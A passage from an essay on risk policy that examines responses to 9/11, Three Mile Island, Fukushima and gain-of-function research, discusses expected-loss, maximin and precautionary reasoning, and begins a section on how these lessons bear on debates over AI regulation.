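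The third team's figures imply that extra miles explain only about 185 of the 327 deaths a month. Stress may explain some of the others. The Association for Psychological Science's *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)* describes a study in which the death rate rose only in the north-east, near the attacks, where people were most upset and where more fatal crashes involved drink or drugs. That conflicts with a later state-by-state comparison, which found larger than usual increases in deaths in 39 of 51 places (the states and Washington, D.C.), and the biggest increases in driving where there was most highway per person.

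*Driving deaths and injuries post-9/11* (Deonandan and Backwell, 2011) found no appreciable change in the death rate during the first 20 days after the attacks, though minor injuries increased. The rise Gigerenzer found was only a few per cent, which would be easy to miss in such a short period.

Fear of a form of transport doesn't always lead to more driving and more road deaths. Gigerenzer notes that after bombs killed about 200 people on Madrid's commuter trains in 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months but did not drive more, and road deaths fell. He suggests this was because Spain had less of a car culture, better public transport and long experience of terrorism.

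These deaths came partly from private fear and partly from policy. Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate that airport delays and security charges caused at least 500 extra road deaths a year by leading people to drive short trips instead of flying. At that rate, six years of these measures would have caused about as many deaths as the attacks, even if passengers had been less afraid.

### What remains of the response to 2001

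Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015, and since July 2025 most passengers have been able to keep their shoes on at airport checkpoints. Most of the other measures have lasted. Both new agencies still exist, and Congress has repeatedly extended an originally temporary program under which the government shares insurers' losses from terrorism.

The journalist James Fallows, whom Mueller and Stewart quote, has a good explanation for why so little of the added security has been removed. A politician who supports more security can say after a year without attacks that it worked, and after an attack that the country needs more. A politician who wants less can never be proved right, and will get the blame for any attack that follows.

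### Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a series of minor equipment failures and serious mistakes by operators partly melted a reactor core at Three Mile Island. The Congressional Budget Office noted that year that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had disowned its main study of accident probabilities two months before the accident. With no trusted estimate to revise, the regulator could justify a large change of mind more easily than a forecaster with a long record could.

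The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, found that the radiation would do almost no physical harm. One of its projections was an average of 0.7 extra cancer deaths among the two million people living within 50 miles. For that projection, the Commission used a Poisson distribution to put the chance of no extra deaths at about 50%, of one at 35% and of two at 12%. On all of its estimates, there would almost certainly be fewer than ten. About 325,000 of the same people would die of cancer for other reasons, so no study could detect any extra deaths from the accident. The main effect on health was severe but short-lived mental stress.

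Some residents never accepted this. *Summary of Findings at Three Mile Island*, by the local campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, cites a study that found a 600% increase in cancer deaths at three places in the path of the radioactive plumes, and a resident's survey that found 23 cancer deaths among 409 families. Both are weak evidence. A few small places can have very high rates by chance, and by the Commission's figures about one in six people in the area would eventually die of cancer anyway, so 23 deaths are hard to interpret without a comparison group. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body with its own interest in the matter, lists official studies that found no measurable effects, including one of pregnant women by Pennsylvania's health department.

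The Commission put the accident's direct cost at $1–2 billion, mostly for replacement electricity. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, 0.7 deaths would add only $7 million. A utility therefore had good reason to become warier of reactors even if it expected no deaths.

The Commission also calculated that even if the reactor core had melted completely, the containment building and the rock beneath it would probably have held in most of the radioactive material, though it could not be certain. It still called for fundamental changes, because the operators had stopped understanding what was happening inside the reactor. That seems a sound reason for reform regardless of how many people the accident hurt.

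### Reactor orders before and after 1979

The decline in US reactor orders began before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so the dates do not support the common story that the accident frightened America out of building reactors. Utilities bought all the country's commercial reactors between 1963 and 1975, except for two in Georgia that opened after that study was published, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017). In the second half of 1974, utilities postponed about half of all nuclear projects and cancelled nine reactors, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. In 1975 and 1976, cancellations outnumbered new orders by nine.

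The main causes were economic. The GAO, Congress's auditor, cites the 1973 oil embargo, the recession that followed, high interest rates and lower forecasts of electricity demand, as well as safety rules that were already increasing in number. The *Abridged history of reactor and fuel cycle technologies development* says growth in energy use fell from 7% a year to 1 or 2%. A utility that had ordered reactors in 1973 to meet 7% growth would have expected demand to double in about ten years, but at 1.5% growth, doubling takes almost 50.

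The accident probably still made a difference. The GAO thought it hardened public opposition and led the regulator to examine the industry more closely, which would have made it more expensive to finish plants under construction and riskier to order new ones. Nobody can tell whether orders would have recovered in the 1980s without the accident. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA* reports that no company started building a new American reactor between 1977 and 2013. The association, an industry group, attributes this more to cheap gas and construction delays than to the accident.

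In September 2024, the owner of Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor announced it would reopen the plant and sell the electricity to Microsoft. The reactor had run for decades after the accident and closed in 2019 because it was losing money.

### Germany after Fukushima

A 2002 law committed Germany to closing its nuclear reactors gradually. In late 2010, Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended their lives by an average of 12 years, but it suspended the extension three days after the March 2011 tsunami in Japan. Eight of the 17 reactors never ran again, and that summer parliament voted to close the others by the end of 2022. The policy had reversed twice within a year and was roughly back to what it had been before the extension.

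Fukushima showed that operators and regulators in a rich country could ignore warnings for years. That was a reason for Germany to inspect its plants and their regulators thoroughly, and perhaps to close the oldest plants during the inspections, but it was a weaker reason to close all of them permanently. The accident gave no new information about tsunami risk in Germany, and the country's reactor safety commission reported in May 2011 that German plants were better protected against floods and power failures than Fukushima had been.

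*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), by the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha, estimates that the reactor closures cost €3–8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution. The economists used hourly data to model how each power station would have run if the closed reactors had stayed open. Coal and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. An earlier version of the paper gave about 1,100 extra deaths and $12 billion a year, so the total depends a good deal on the assumptions.

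German reactors produced about 40 billion kilowatt-hours less in 2012 than in 2010. Burning coal releases around 0.9 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, so if coal had filled the whole gap, it would have added roughly 36 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

Whether the closures were worth their cost depends on the accident rate. Suppose they removed ten reactors and a meltdown would cost €200 billion, roughly what the Japanese government expected to pay for Fukushima. At 6.7 meltdowns per 10,000 reactor-years, the highest steady rate in Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's comparison, the closures prevent an expected loss of €1.3 billion a year, less than half of the lowest estimate of their cost. At the highest rate overall, 19.5 per 10,000, they prevent an expected loss of €3.9 billion a year, which would just justify them if their cost was near the bottom of the range. That rate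 is hard to believe, for the reasons given earlier, and well-run German plants were probably safer than average.

Defenders of the phase-out have two reasonable replies. First, the estimate treats Germany's wind and solar capacity as fixed, so it is too high if giving up nuclear power led the country to build more of both. Second, many Germans objected to leaving nuclear waste to later generations, and that objection rests on values rather than a misjudged probability. But a government with those values could still have closed its coal plants before its nuclear ones.

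### Japan after Fukushima

Japan had more to learn from the Fukushima accident, since its own regulator had failed. Before the accident, nuclear power had supplied more than a quarter of the country's electricity. Reactors then shut down one by one for routine inspections, and local governments and a frightened public would not let them restart. By May 2012 every reactor had stopped. Utilities burned imported gas, oil and coal instead, so carbon emissions from power stations rose.

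Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi studied the effects of Japan's nuclear shutdown after the Fukushima accident in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019). Electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions. People used less electricity, including for heating, and more of them died in very cold weather. The paper attributes at least 1,280 deaths in 21 cities, home to 28% of Japan's population, to higher prices between 2011 and 2014. If the rest of the country responded in the same way, the total would be about 4,600.

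By comparison, the paper puts deaths from the evacuation around the plant at 1,232. The Japanese government has linked one death, from lung cancer, to radiation. Many of those who died in the evacuation were old or ill, and the move itself harmed them.

The estimate depends on separating the effect of prices from everything else that changed in Japan after the tsunami. For example, the government also asked everyone to save electricity, and some households may have turned down the heating for that reason. But that appeal was also a result of the shutdown, so if it contributed to the deaths, that would mainly change which part of the policy caused them.

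Japan had a better case than Germany for stopping its reactors temporarily, because it needed new safety rules and a regulator that people could trust. That case weakened the longer the pause lasted. Japan set up the regulator in September 2012, but no reactor restarted under the new rules until August 2015, and many more stayed shut for years after that.

### The return of nuclear power

Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023. It had kept them running a few months past their deadline because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had cut its gas supply. The current chancellor, Friedrich Merz, has called the phase-out a mistake, but none of the reactors has reopened and their owners are dismantling them.

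In 2025, Japan's government dropped its long-standing commitment to rely on nuclear power as little as possible. In January 2026, the owner of Fukushima Daiichi restarted a reactor at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, the first reactor the company had restarted since the accident. Belgium's parliament repealed its nuclear phase-out law in May 2025. Taiwan closed its last reactor the same month. A majority of voters in a referendum that August supported reopening it, but the measure failed because too few people voted.

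These reversals are not good evidence that the original decisions were overreactions, because conditions changed in the meantime. Gas became more expensive, governments became more worried about carbon, and demand for electricity began to grow again, so a country could have been right to close reactors in 2011 and still be right to want them in 2025. But a closed reactor is hard to restart, which was a reason in 2011 to choose a long pause over a permanent closure.

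### COVID-19 and dangerous virus research

The American debate over risky virus research also began before the Covid-19 pandemic made it famous. In 2011, two laboratories announced that they had made bird flu spread between ferrets through the air. In 2014, after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples, the government paused funding for some "gain-of-function" research, which gives a germ new abilities such as spreading more easily. It lifted the pause in 2017 and introduced a review process for the riskiest projects.

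After the pandemic, the Biden administration published a stricter policy on research on dangerous pathogens in May 2024, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an order to replace it. The order ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. It also paused such research in the United States until officials wrote a new policy, which they had 120 days to do. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal funding for up to five years.

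In the summer of 2025, the National Institutes of Health, the country's main funder of medical research, halted all or part of dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis. The 120 days ran out in early September without a new policy, leaving researchers with a pause whose limits nobody had clearly defined.

A change of president explains the timing of the order better than panic, which is implausible more than five years after the pandemic began. The origin of the virus was also still disputed. In January 2025, the CIA said with low confidence that a laboratory origin was more likely, while other American agencies leaned towards a natural one. That June, an expert group advising the World Health Organization concluded that the available evidence favoured a spread from animals, but the group could not rule out a laboratory origin because China had not shared the data it needed.

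### How much the origin matters

By Alexander's figures, learning that the pandemic came from a laboratory would change the best estimate of the danger too little to alter most people's view of a ban. Mueller and Stewart's break-even method supports the same conclusion. If a pandemic costs $10 trillion and the pause costs $500 million a year in lost research (both figures are illustrative), the pause is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of a pandemic by at least one in 20,000. Someone could easily believe it does without thinking that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. SARS escaped from a laboratory in Beijing in 2004, and many virologists think the 1977 flu pandemic began with a laboratory or a vaccine trial, because the strain was nearly identical to one from the 1950s.

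The value of the lost research is harder to judge. If it would have helped scientists spot or treat the next natural pandemic, the pause could raise the total risk. Supporters say such research does help, critics say it has produced little of practical use, and no one has measured its benefits well enough to settle the matter.

The origin matters more for choosing the remedy. If the virus passed from animals to people at a market, the most relevant measures concern the wildlife trade. If researchers collected a natural virus and one of them caught it, the most relevant measures concern fieldwork and laboratory safety, and a ban on gain-of-function research would not have helped. The pandemic would be direct evidence for the order's restrictions only if scientists had altered the virus. People who argue about "the lab leak" often fail to distinguish the last two possibilities.

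### Which case fits the charge

Of these cases, American security spending after 2001 best fits the charge of overreaction. A strong response was reasonable for the first year or two, when thousands of terrorist operatives might have been in the country. But the spending continued after that fear had proved unfounded, and even on assumptions fairly generous to it, it cost several times what it was worth. The main dispute is over how many attacks it deterred, which nobody can observe. Estimates of the extra road deaths after the attacks range from several hundred to 2,300, and researchers disagree about how many were caused by fear of flying.

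The collapse in reactor orders blamed on Three Mile Island began five years before the accident, and Japan had good reason to stop its reactors temporarily. Germany's closures look like an overreaction, though a smaller one than the security spending, and a much higher accident rate or a large boost to renewable energy could change that conclusion. The restrictions on virus research are the hardest to call an overreaction. They may be badly drafted, but the danger they address could justify them even if COVID-19 came from a market.

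## How governments can weigh an improbable catastrophe

The restrictions on virus research could be worth having even though a pandemic from a laboratory is unlikely in any given year. To judge whether they are, a government can start from expected loss, as economists usually do. If a disaster has a yearly probability *p* and would cost *L*, a measure that removes a fraction *f* of the risk is worth up to *f* × *p* × *L* a year.

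Suppose the disaster would cost $10 trillion and the measure would remove 10% of the risk.

| Yearly chance of the disaster | Most the measure is worth per year |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million |
| 1 in a million | $1 million |

If the measure costs $50 million a year, it pays for itself when the yearly chance of disaster is above one in 20,000. An official who puts the chance at one in 10,000 should support it, and one who puts it at one in a million should oppose it, though both would call the disaster extremely unlikely. To decide, officials need to agree only on whether the chance is above one in 20,000.

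For a disaster that kills people, *L* has to include the deaths. A one-in-a-million yearly chance that everyone on Earth will die is a one-in-a-million yearly risk to each person. At the illustrative $10 million per death prevented, removing a tenth of that risk is worth $1 a year to each person, or about $8 billion a year in total. The $8 billion is too high because most of the world could not afford to pay at that rate, but it also leaves out any value that future generations have.

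### A lower bar for worse disasters

The philosopher Huw Price has turned this arithmetic into a rule of thumb. The worse a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price (2022) suggested the slogan "High stakes/low bar" in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, a paper about how scientists treated claims of cold fusion. In the example above, if the loss were $100 trillion instead of $10 trillion, the $50 million measure would pay for itself at a probability of one in 200,000.

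Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, uses the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 to show what happens when people ignore the rule. NASA's managers said they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers thought the risk was about one in 100. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster. At one in 100, the chance of 24 safe flights is 79%, so the record could not show which group was right. (NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.)

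Suppose losing a shuttle and its crew cost $3 billion. The expected loss per launch would be $30,000 by the managers' estimate of the risk and $30 million by the engineers'. Engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets had warned that freezing weather could make the seals fail, so the risk that morning was higher than usual, and a few days' delay would have cost much less than the expected loss from launching.

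Price also argues that the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to dismiss a catastrophic risk, because wrongly dismissing it does much more harm than wrongly taking it seriously. Emergency rooms already work this way. If sending home a patient with a heart attack is 100 times as bad as keeping a healthy one overnight, doctors should keep anyone whose chance of a heart attack is above about 1%, and nearly all the patients they keep near that threshold will be healthy.

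This is a good rule for deciding what to investigate, but it helps less in deciding what to do next, because a $1 million study is justified at a much lower probability of catastrophe than a ban that costs billions. The government also still needs an estimate of that probability.

### Estimates that are weaker than they look

Some published probabilities are assumptions that were mistaken for estimates. *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (Sandman, 2016) describes how this happened with a 0.1% yearly chance of human extinction. The Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change, had assumed that figure for convenience in a modelling exercise about future generations. The Global Priorities Project then quoted it as an estimate, and The Atlantic reported that a typical person was over five times more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash. Both published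 corrections. A government that took 0.1% as an estimate would value the measure in the table at $1 billion a year.

A careful estimate can mislead too if it is very small. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when experts put a risk at one in a billion, they mean that it is one in a billion if their argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

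P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and if it does, the catastrophe has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening. The second term is then one in a million, so the risk is about 1,000 times as high as the experts' figure. The measure in the table would be worth about $1 million a year instead of $1,000.

It is reasonable to assume that at least one argument in 1,000 is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if all papers got as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Experts also make serious mistakes when they know that lives are at stake. In 1954, the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected a yield of four to eight megatons. The bomb yielded 15, because their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy, and the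 fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

The safety case for a particle collider on Long Island, New York, had a similar weakness. Some people feared that the collider could create a form of matter that would convert the Earth into the same matter. An influential analysis put the chance below two in a billion per year, but its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake was 0.3%.

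After the collider had run for five years, two researchers found a flaw in the reasoning. The analysis had relied partly on the Earth having survived cosmic rays so far, but if they had destroyed it, nobody would have been alive to observe that. In this case the corrected estimate was even lower, less than one in a trillion.

When a risk estimate is already close to zero, a flaw in it could mean the true risk is much higher, but the true risk can hardly be lower. Ord and colleagues argue that a risk can be acceptable even though no argument is certain, because a second, independent argument helps a great deal. If three independent arguments each have a one-in-1,000 chance of failing, the chance that they all fail is one in a billion. In practice the arguments are rarely fully independent, because physicists share the same training and theories.

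The hardest number to defend is the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument fails. A flaw in the argument doesn't show that the activity is dangerous. If the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the overall risk in the first example rises only from one in a billion to two in a billion. For the Large Hadron Collider, the larger machine near Geneva, Ord and colleagues calculated that this chance would have to be below 0.15% to keep expected deaths under 1,000, even if the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed. They thought nobody had justified such a low number. However, most of the feared disasters required several speculative ideas in physics to all be true, which is a fairly good reason to put the chance below 0.15%.

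### When nobody can give a probability

The evidence may not support any probability estimate. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it in 1921 from risk, where people know the odds. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, gives the example of an urn that contains 250 blue and green balls in an unknown proportion. A player wins $1,000 for drawing a blue ball and loses $1,000 for drawing a green one. Her willingness to play might reveal what she believes about the proportion, but it isn't evidence of the actual proportion. Milton Friedman and other economists deny that the distinction between risk and uncertainty matters, since people have to choose anyway and can always act as if they had assigned a probability.

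A government often needs only a range of possible benefits to decide on a regulation. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should adopt it even if nobody knows where in that range they fall. When the range runs from far below the cost to far above it, some people use the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad.

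The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose one option gives you either $100 or a bullet, and the other gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. He argues that if you know nothing about the odds, you should take the second. Gardiner applies the rule only under three conditions borrowed from John Rawls: there are no reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about the gains she gives up, and the other options could end in disaster. He adds that the disaster must be realistic.

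Few real policies meet the condition about gains. Sunstein imagines a technology that will either bring in $2 billion a year or lose $10 million. A government following maximin would ban it to avoid losing the $10 million, which is absurd. His article *Maximin* concludes that the rule would usually make people worse off, though it is attractive in some circumstances. He suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much society would lose by avoiding it. Governments may be able to answer both questions even when they don't know the probabilities.

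A common objection is that maximin makes sense only for someone who is infinitely averse to risk. Sunstein replies that this assumes people know the odds, when the rule is meant for cases in which they don't. But he also sees a puzzle in Gardiner's version, because anyone who dismisses a disaster as unrealistic has already roughly judged its probability. So in practice a government can't avoid judging probability entirely, and should at least say whether it thinks the chance is nearer one in 100 or one in a million.

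### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a related idea with weak and strong versions. The 1992 Rio Declaration states a weak version, that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Environmentalists who met at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998 adopted a strong version, which calls for precautions even when nobody has established cause and effect and puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead with an activity.

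In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) accepts the weak version of the precautionary principle but argues that the strong version forbids every option, including doing nothing. Long trials of a new drug protect patients from side effects, but other patients may die waiting for it. Closing nuclear plants removes one danger, but burning coal in their place creates another, as happened in Germany.

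Cutting the limit on arsenic in American drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives a year or more than 100. But the cost would also make people poorer, and poorer people tend to die younger. Estimates of how much regulatory spending leads to one death range from $7 million to $50 million, so the stricter limit might also cause between four and 29 deaths a year. A strong precautionary principle would forbid both limits, because either could lead to deaths. An expected-loss calculation can help regulators choose between them. At $10 million per death prevented, the stricter limit is worth adopting if it saves more than about 20 lives a year, before counting any deaths from lost income.

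Defenders of the precautionary principle can answer that officials tend to neglect distant dangers, and that a bias towards caution may roughly offset that neglect. Sunstein agrees that this is sometimes true. His objection that the principle leads to paralysis is also strongest when the dangers of acting and not acting are similar. A regulator who delays a drug by mistake can approve it next year, but nobody can recall a virus that has spread around the world. It is reasonable to be more cautious about mistakes that can't be undone, and a principle that requires this is close to an expected-loss calculation that gives irreversible harms extra weight.

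### A loss with no upper limit

The economist Weitzman argued that the expected loss from some catastrophes may have no upper limit. His example in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2008) is extreme global warming. Nobody knows exactly how sensitive the climate is, and people have never experienced warming on that scale. Someone estimating the spread of possible outcomes from limited data should give extreme outcomes a higher probability than a bell curve would, which statisticians call a fat tail.

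His "dismal theorem" combines a fat tail with a standard assumption about how much more an extra dollar is worth to people when they are poorer. Suppose an extra dollar becomes four times as valuable to people each time their consumption halves. Suppose also that consumption has a 1% chance of falling to half of today's level, a 0.5% chance of falling to a quarter, a 0.25% chance of falling to an eighth, and so on. Multiplying each probability by the value of an extra dollar in that outcome gives 0.04, 0.08, 0.16 and so on. Each worse outcome adds twice as much as the last, so the total grows without limit. People today should then be willing to make any sacrifice to provide one more guaranteed dollar in the future, and cost-benefit analysis no longer gives a usable answer.

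If each outcome were an eighth as likely as the one before it, the terms would shrink and add up to only 0.08. Weitzman's curve is more complicated, but his result also depends on whether the probability of disasters falls faster than their severity rises.

Nordhaus (2010), another economist, emphasised that the theorem holds only if consumption can fall arbitrarily close to zero and the value of an extra dollar keeps rising as consumption falls. With a floor at 1/32 of today's consumption, the total in the first example is 1.24. With a floor at 1/1,024, it is about 41. The answer therefore depends mostly on a floor that nobody knows how to measure. The assumptions also imply that people would pay anything to avoid the slightest chance of ruin, but people accept a small risk of death whenever they cross a road.

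Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was much more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details. One of those ideas survives the criticism. Weitzman (2009) argued that fat tails can easily matter more than the discount rate, which economists had debated for years and which determines how much less a future loss counts than a present one. An analysis that considers only the most likely amount of warming could therefore miss most of the expected loss.

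### Several catastrophes at once

Governments usually assess one catastrophe at a time. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that this can give the wrong answer when prevention is expensive. Suppose a society faces ten independent catastrophes. It would permanently give up 10% of its income to eliminate any one of them, and eliminating each costs 8%. Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own. But paying for all ten would take 57% of the society's income, and under one assumption about the value of an extra dollar, eliminating all ten is worth only 53%.

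To find the best number of projects, Martin and Pindyck compare how the benefits and costs build up. With the figures in this example, the society should choose the number *n* that makes

(1 + 0.111*n*) / 1.087^*n*

as large as possible. The benefits add up, but the costs multiply, because each project leaves people poorer and makes the next one more painful to pay for. The ratio is 1.022 for one project, 1.034 for two and 1.038 for three, and it falls again from the fourth project on. The society should get rid of three catastrophes and live with the other seven.

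Sunstein asks what a society should do if it faces 10, 20 or 1,000 hazards that could each be catastrophic. If it applied maximin to all of them, always choosing the policy with the least bad worst case, it could run out of money. This problem matters much less for most real precautions, which cost a tiny share of national income. If ten projects each cost 0.08% of income and were each worth 0.1%, all ten would be worth doing.

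### Tiny chances of vast losses

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, invented a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom later retold. An unarmed stranger demands your wallet and says that if you refuse, he will use magic to kill an enormous number of people. Suppose you think there is a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that he is telling the truth. If he threatens 100 quadrillion people, the expected number of deaths from refusing is 100, and preventing them seems worth a wallet. If you still refuse, he can name a larger number.

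A government that ignored all risks below some probability could let many small risks add up. For example, it might license 1,000 factories that each had a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, and the chance of a disaster at one or more of them would be about one in 1,000. It would do better to treat a threat as less believable the more victims it involves, because a person making a threat can easily inflate the number. If the probability falls as fast as the number of victims rises, inflating the number does not raise the expected loss. Taken too far, though, this rule would make it impossible to believe in any very large danger, whatever the evidence.

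Ord and colleagues face the same problem, since nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. Price concedes that the worry is reasonable when probabilities are tiny, and says governments will have to rely on the expertise of the people who raise the alarm. Relying on expertise helps governments dismiss a stranger in the street, but it helps less when the experts disagree.

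The fraction *f* in the expected-loss formula also helps here. Handing over the wallet might do nothing, or might encourage more muggers. But a large asteroid impact has a known mechanism, astronomers can estimate the odds, and finding the asteroid early gives governments time to deflect it. It therefore makes sense to pay for telescopes and refuse the mugger, even if both dangers are very unlikely.

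### Reviewing costs and benefits

A government can know all this and still spend too much after a disaster and too little before the next one. Institutions may help if they apply the same standards in quiet years as in frightening ones. Since 1981, a White House office has reviewed the costs and benefits of major federal regulations. Courts provide another check. In 1980, the Supreme Court required the workplace safety agency to show a "significant" risk before regulating a toxic substance, and in 1991 an appeals court struck down a ban on asbestos because the ban's costs were out of proportion to its benefits. Sunstein thinks such rulings guard against probability neglect.

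A Harvard group estimated in 1995 that the American government could save 60,000 more lives a year, without spending more, if it set better priorities. The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling has objected that calculations of this kind include many expensive rules that the government never adopted. The estimate also assumes ideal priorities, so it doesn't show how much review has achieved in practice.

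Review can also prompt agencies to address neglected risks. In 2001, the White House office began writing to agencies to urge them to act on overlooked dangers. In one letter, it asked the Food and Drug Administration to require food labels to list trans fat, which raises the risk of heart disease. The agency did so in 2003, but it had already proposed the labels in 1999, so the letter may only have sped them up.

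The office does not review laws passed by Congress, so it could not have stopped the creation of the Department of Homeland Security. A duty to weigh costs and benefits also does not guarantee that an agency will do it well, as that department's lack of numerical risk estimates showed.

Review can also block measures that are worth having. After the 1991 ruling, the Environmental Protection Agency hardly used its power to ban existing chemicals until Congress rewrote the law in 2016, and it did not ban the main type of asbestos still in use until 2024. The court had good reason to question some parts of the original ban, such as those that would have cost tens of millions of dollars per life saved, but its ruling discouraged the agency from attempting better bans.

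A review can leave out a danger because it is hard to measure, which has the same effect as setting the risk at zero. Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would not discuss terrorist attacks in its environmental reviews because it could not quantify the risk. The commission could have stated how likely an attack would need to be for extra protection to pay for itself, as Mueller and Stewart did for security spending.

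Waiting for better data also has drawbacks. Sunstein quotes 2003 White House guidance that told agencies to consider postponing a decision when they lacked data but warned that delay could be expensive. In the first weeks of a pandemic, waiting a month for analysis may do more harm than issuing a mistaken rule that the government can soon withdraw.

### Protecting agencies from pressure

Another remedy is to give some decisions to people who don't face voters after each disaster. Stephen Breyer, a former Supreme Court justice, proposed a small group of experts with the power to move money from minor risks to major ones. Others have proposed a committee of Congress that would rank risks of every kind. Congress has adopted neither idea, so nobody knows how well either would work.

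The closest evidence comes from central banks. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth. This correlation may not be causal, since countries that dislike inflation may also be more willing to make their central banks independent. Central banks also get new inflation figures every month, whereas an agency that guards against a once-a-century disaster could do its job badly for decades before anyone noticed.

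Japan's nuclear regulator ignored evidence of large tsunamis when few people were paying attention. It was too close to the industry, so more distance from the public would not have helped. An independent agency therefore needs critics with the time and expertise to find its mistakes. Ord and colleagues suggest that one team assess a risk as objectively as possible while a second tries to show that the danger is real, and that each criticise the other's work. This might have helped at Love Canal, where alarming studies reached the public before other scientists had checked them.

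### Deciding in advance

Governments can also agree on how they will respond before a threat appears. An international network of astronomers, for example, has a rule that it will issue a warning if an asteroid more than ten metres wide has at least a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. In January 2025, an asteroid big enough to destroy a city crossed that threshold. The estimated chance of an impact in 2032 rose to about 3% in February, then fell to almost nothing within days as astronomers measured the orbit more precisely. Space agencies had responded mainly by making more observations, which was the right response because better data could quickly change the estimate.

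Triggers can release money too. In July 2020, forecasts of severe flooding in Bangladesh triggered payments that the World Food Programme had already planned, and thousands of families received cash before the water peaked. Ashley Pople and colleagues found that these families were about a third less likely to go a day without eating than similar families who had not received the money. Floods are common in Bangladesh, so planners had plenty of data for choosing the trigger. Choosing one for a disaster that has never happened is much harder, and a poor choice could delay action while officials wait for a threshold that the danger never visibly crosses.

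A town can budget the same way. The council that spent $3 million a year for three years after a flood, when $1 million was enough, could have put the extra $6 million into a fund. That would have covered its later shortfall of $800,000 a year for seven and a half years. Saving some of the money while voters still want to spend it may be easier than persuading them to spend more later.

### Review dates and expiry clauses

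An expiry clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This should make it easier to remove measures adopted in a panic, but legislatures often renew them anyway. Sixteen surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of September 2001, were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The bulk collection of phone records relied on one of the other two, and when that power was about to expire in 2015, Congress had to vote on the programme and chose to end it. By then, Edward Snowden's leaks had turned many people against the programme, so the deadline alone was probably not enough to end it.

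Expiry clauses are riskier for measures against rare disasters than for other measures. Legislators may let a useful protection lapse because ten years have passed without a disaster. A deadline can also fail if officials face no consequences for missing it, as happened with the 120-day deadline for a new policy on virus research.

A review date is safer for such measures if the law stays in force until the legislature votes to change it. When the legislature adopts a measure, it should record its estimates of the catastrophe's probability, the loss it would cause and how much the measure would reduce the risk. Reviewers can then check whether new evidence changes any of these estimates.

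## What the pattern implies for debates about AI risk

Both sides of the debate over AI regulation appeal to how the public has reacted to past risks. Some opponents say that fear of AI is another panic and will lead to bad laws. Some supporters reply that people neglect an unprecedented danger until it happens, and that nobody would be left to learn from human extinction. People do panic and do neglect new dangers, so neither habit shows how dangerous AI is.

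### Alarm about AI as a panic

*The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) traces the alarm about AI through news stories. In June 2022, a Google engineer claimed that one of the company's language models was sentient. In February 2023, a New York Times columnist published a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and Microsoft's chief technology officer later called it one of the most-read stories in the newspaper's history. That June, Time magazine put "The End of Humanity" on its cover. The paper argues that news outlets competed to make the most outlandish claims, that extinction crowded out other risks, and that frightened legislators may block useful inventions.

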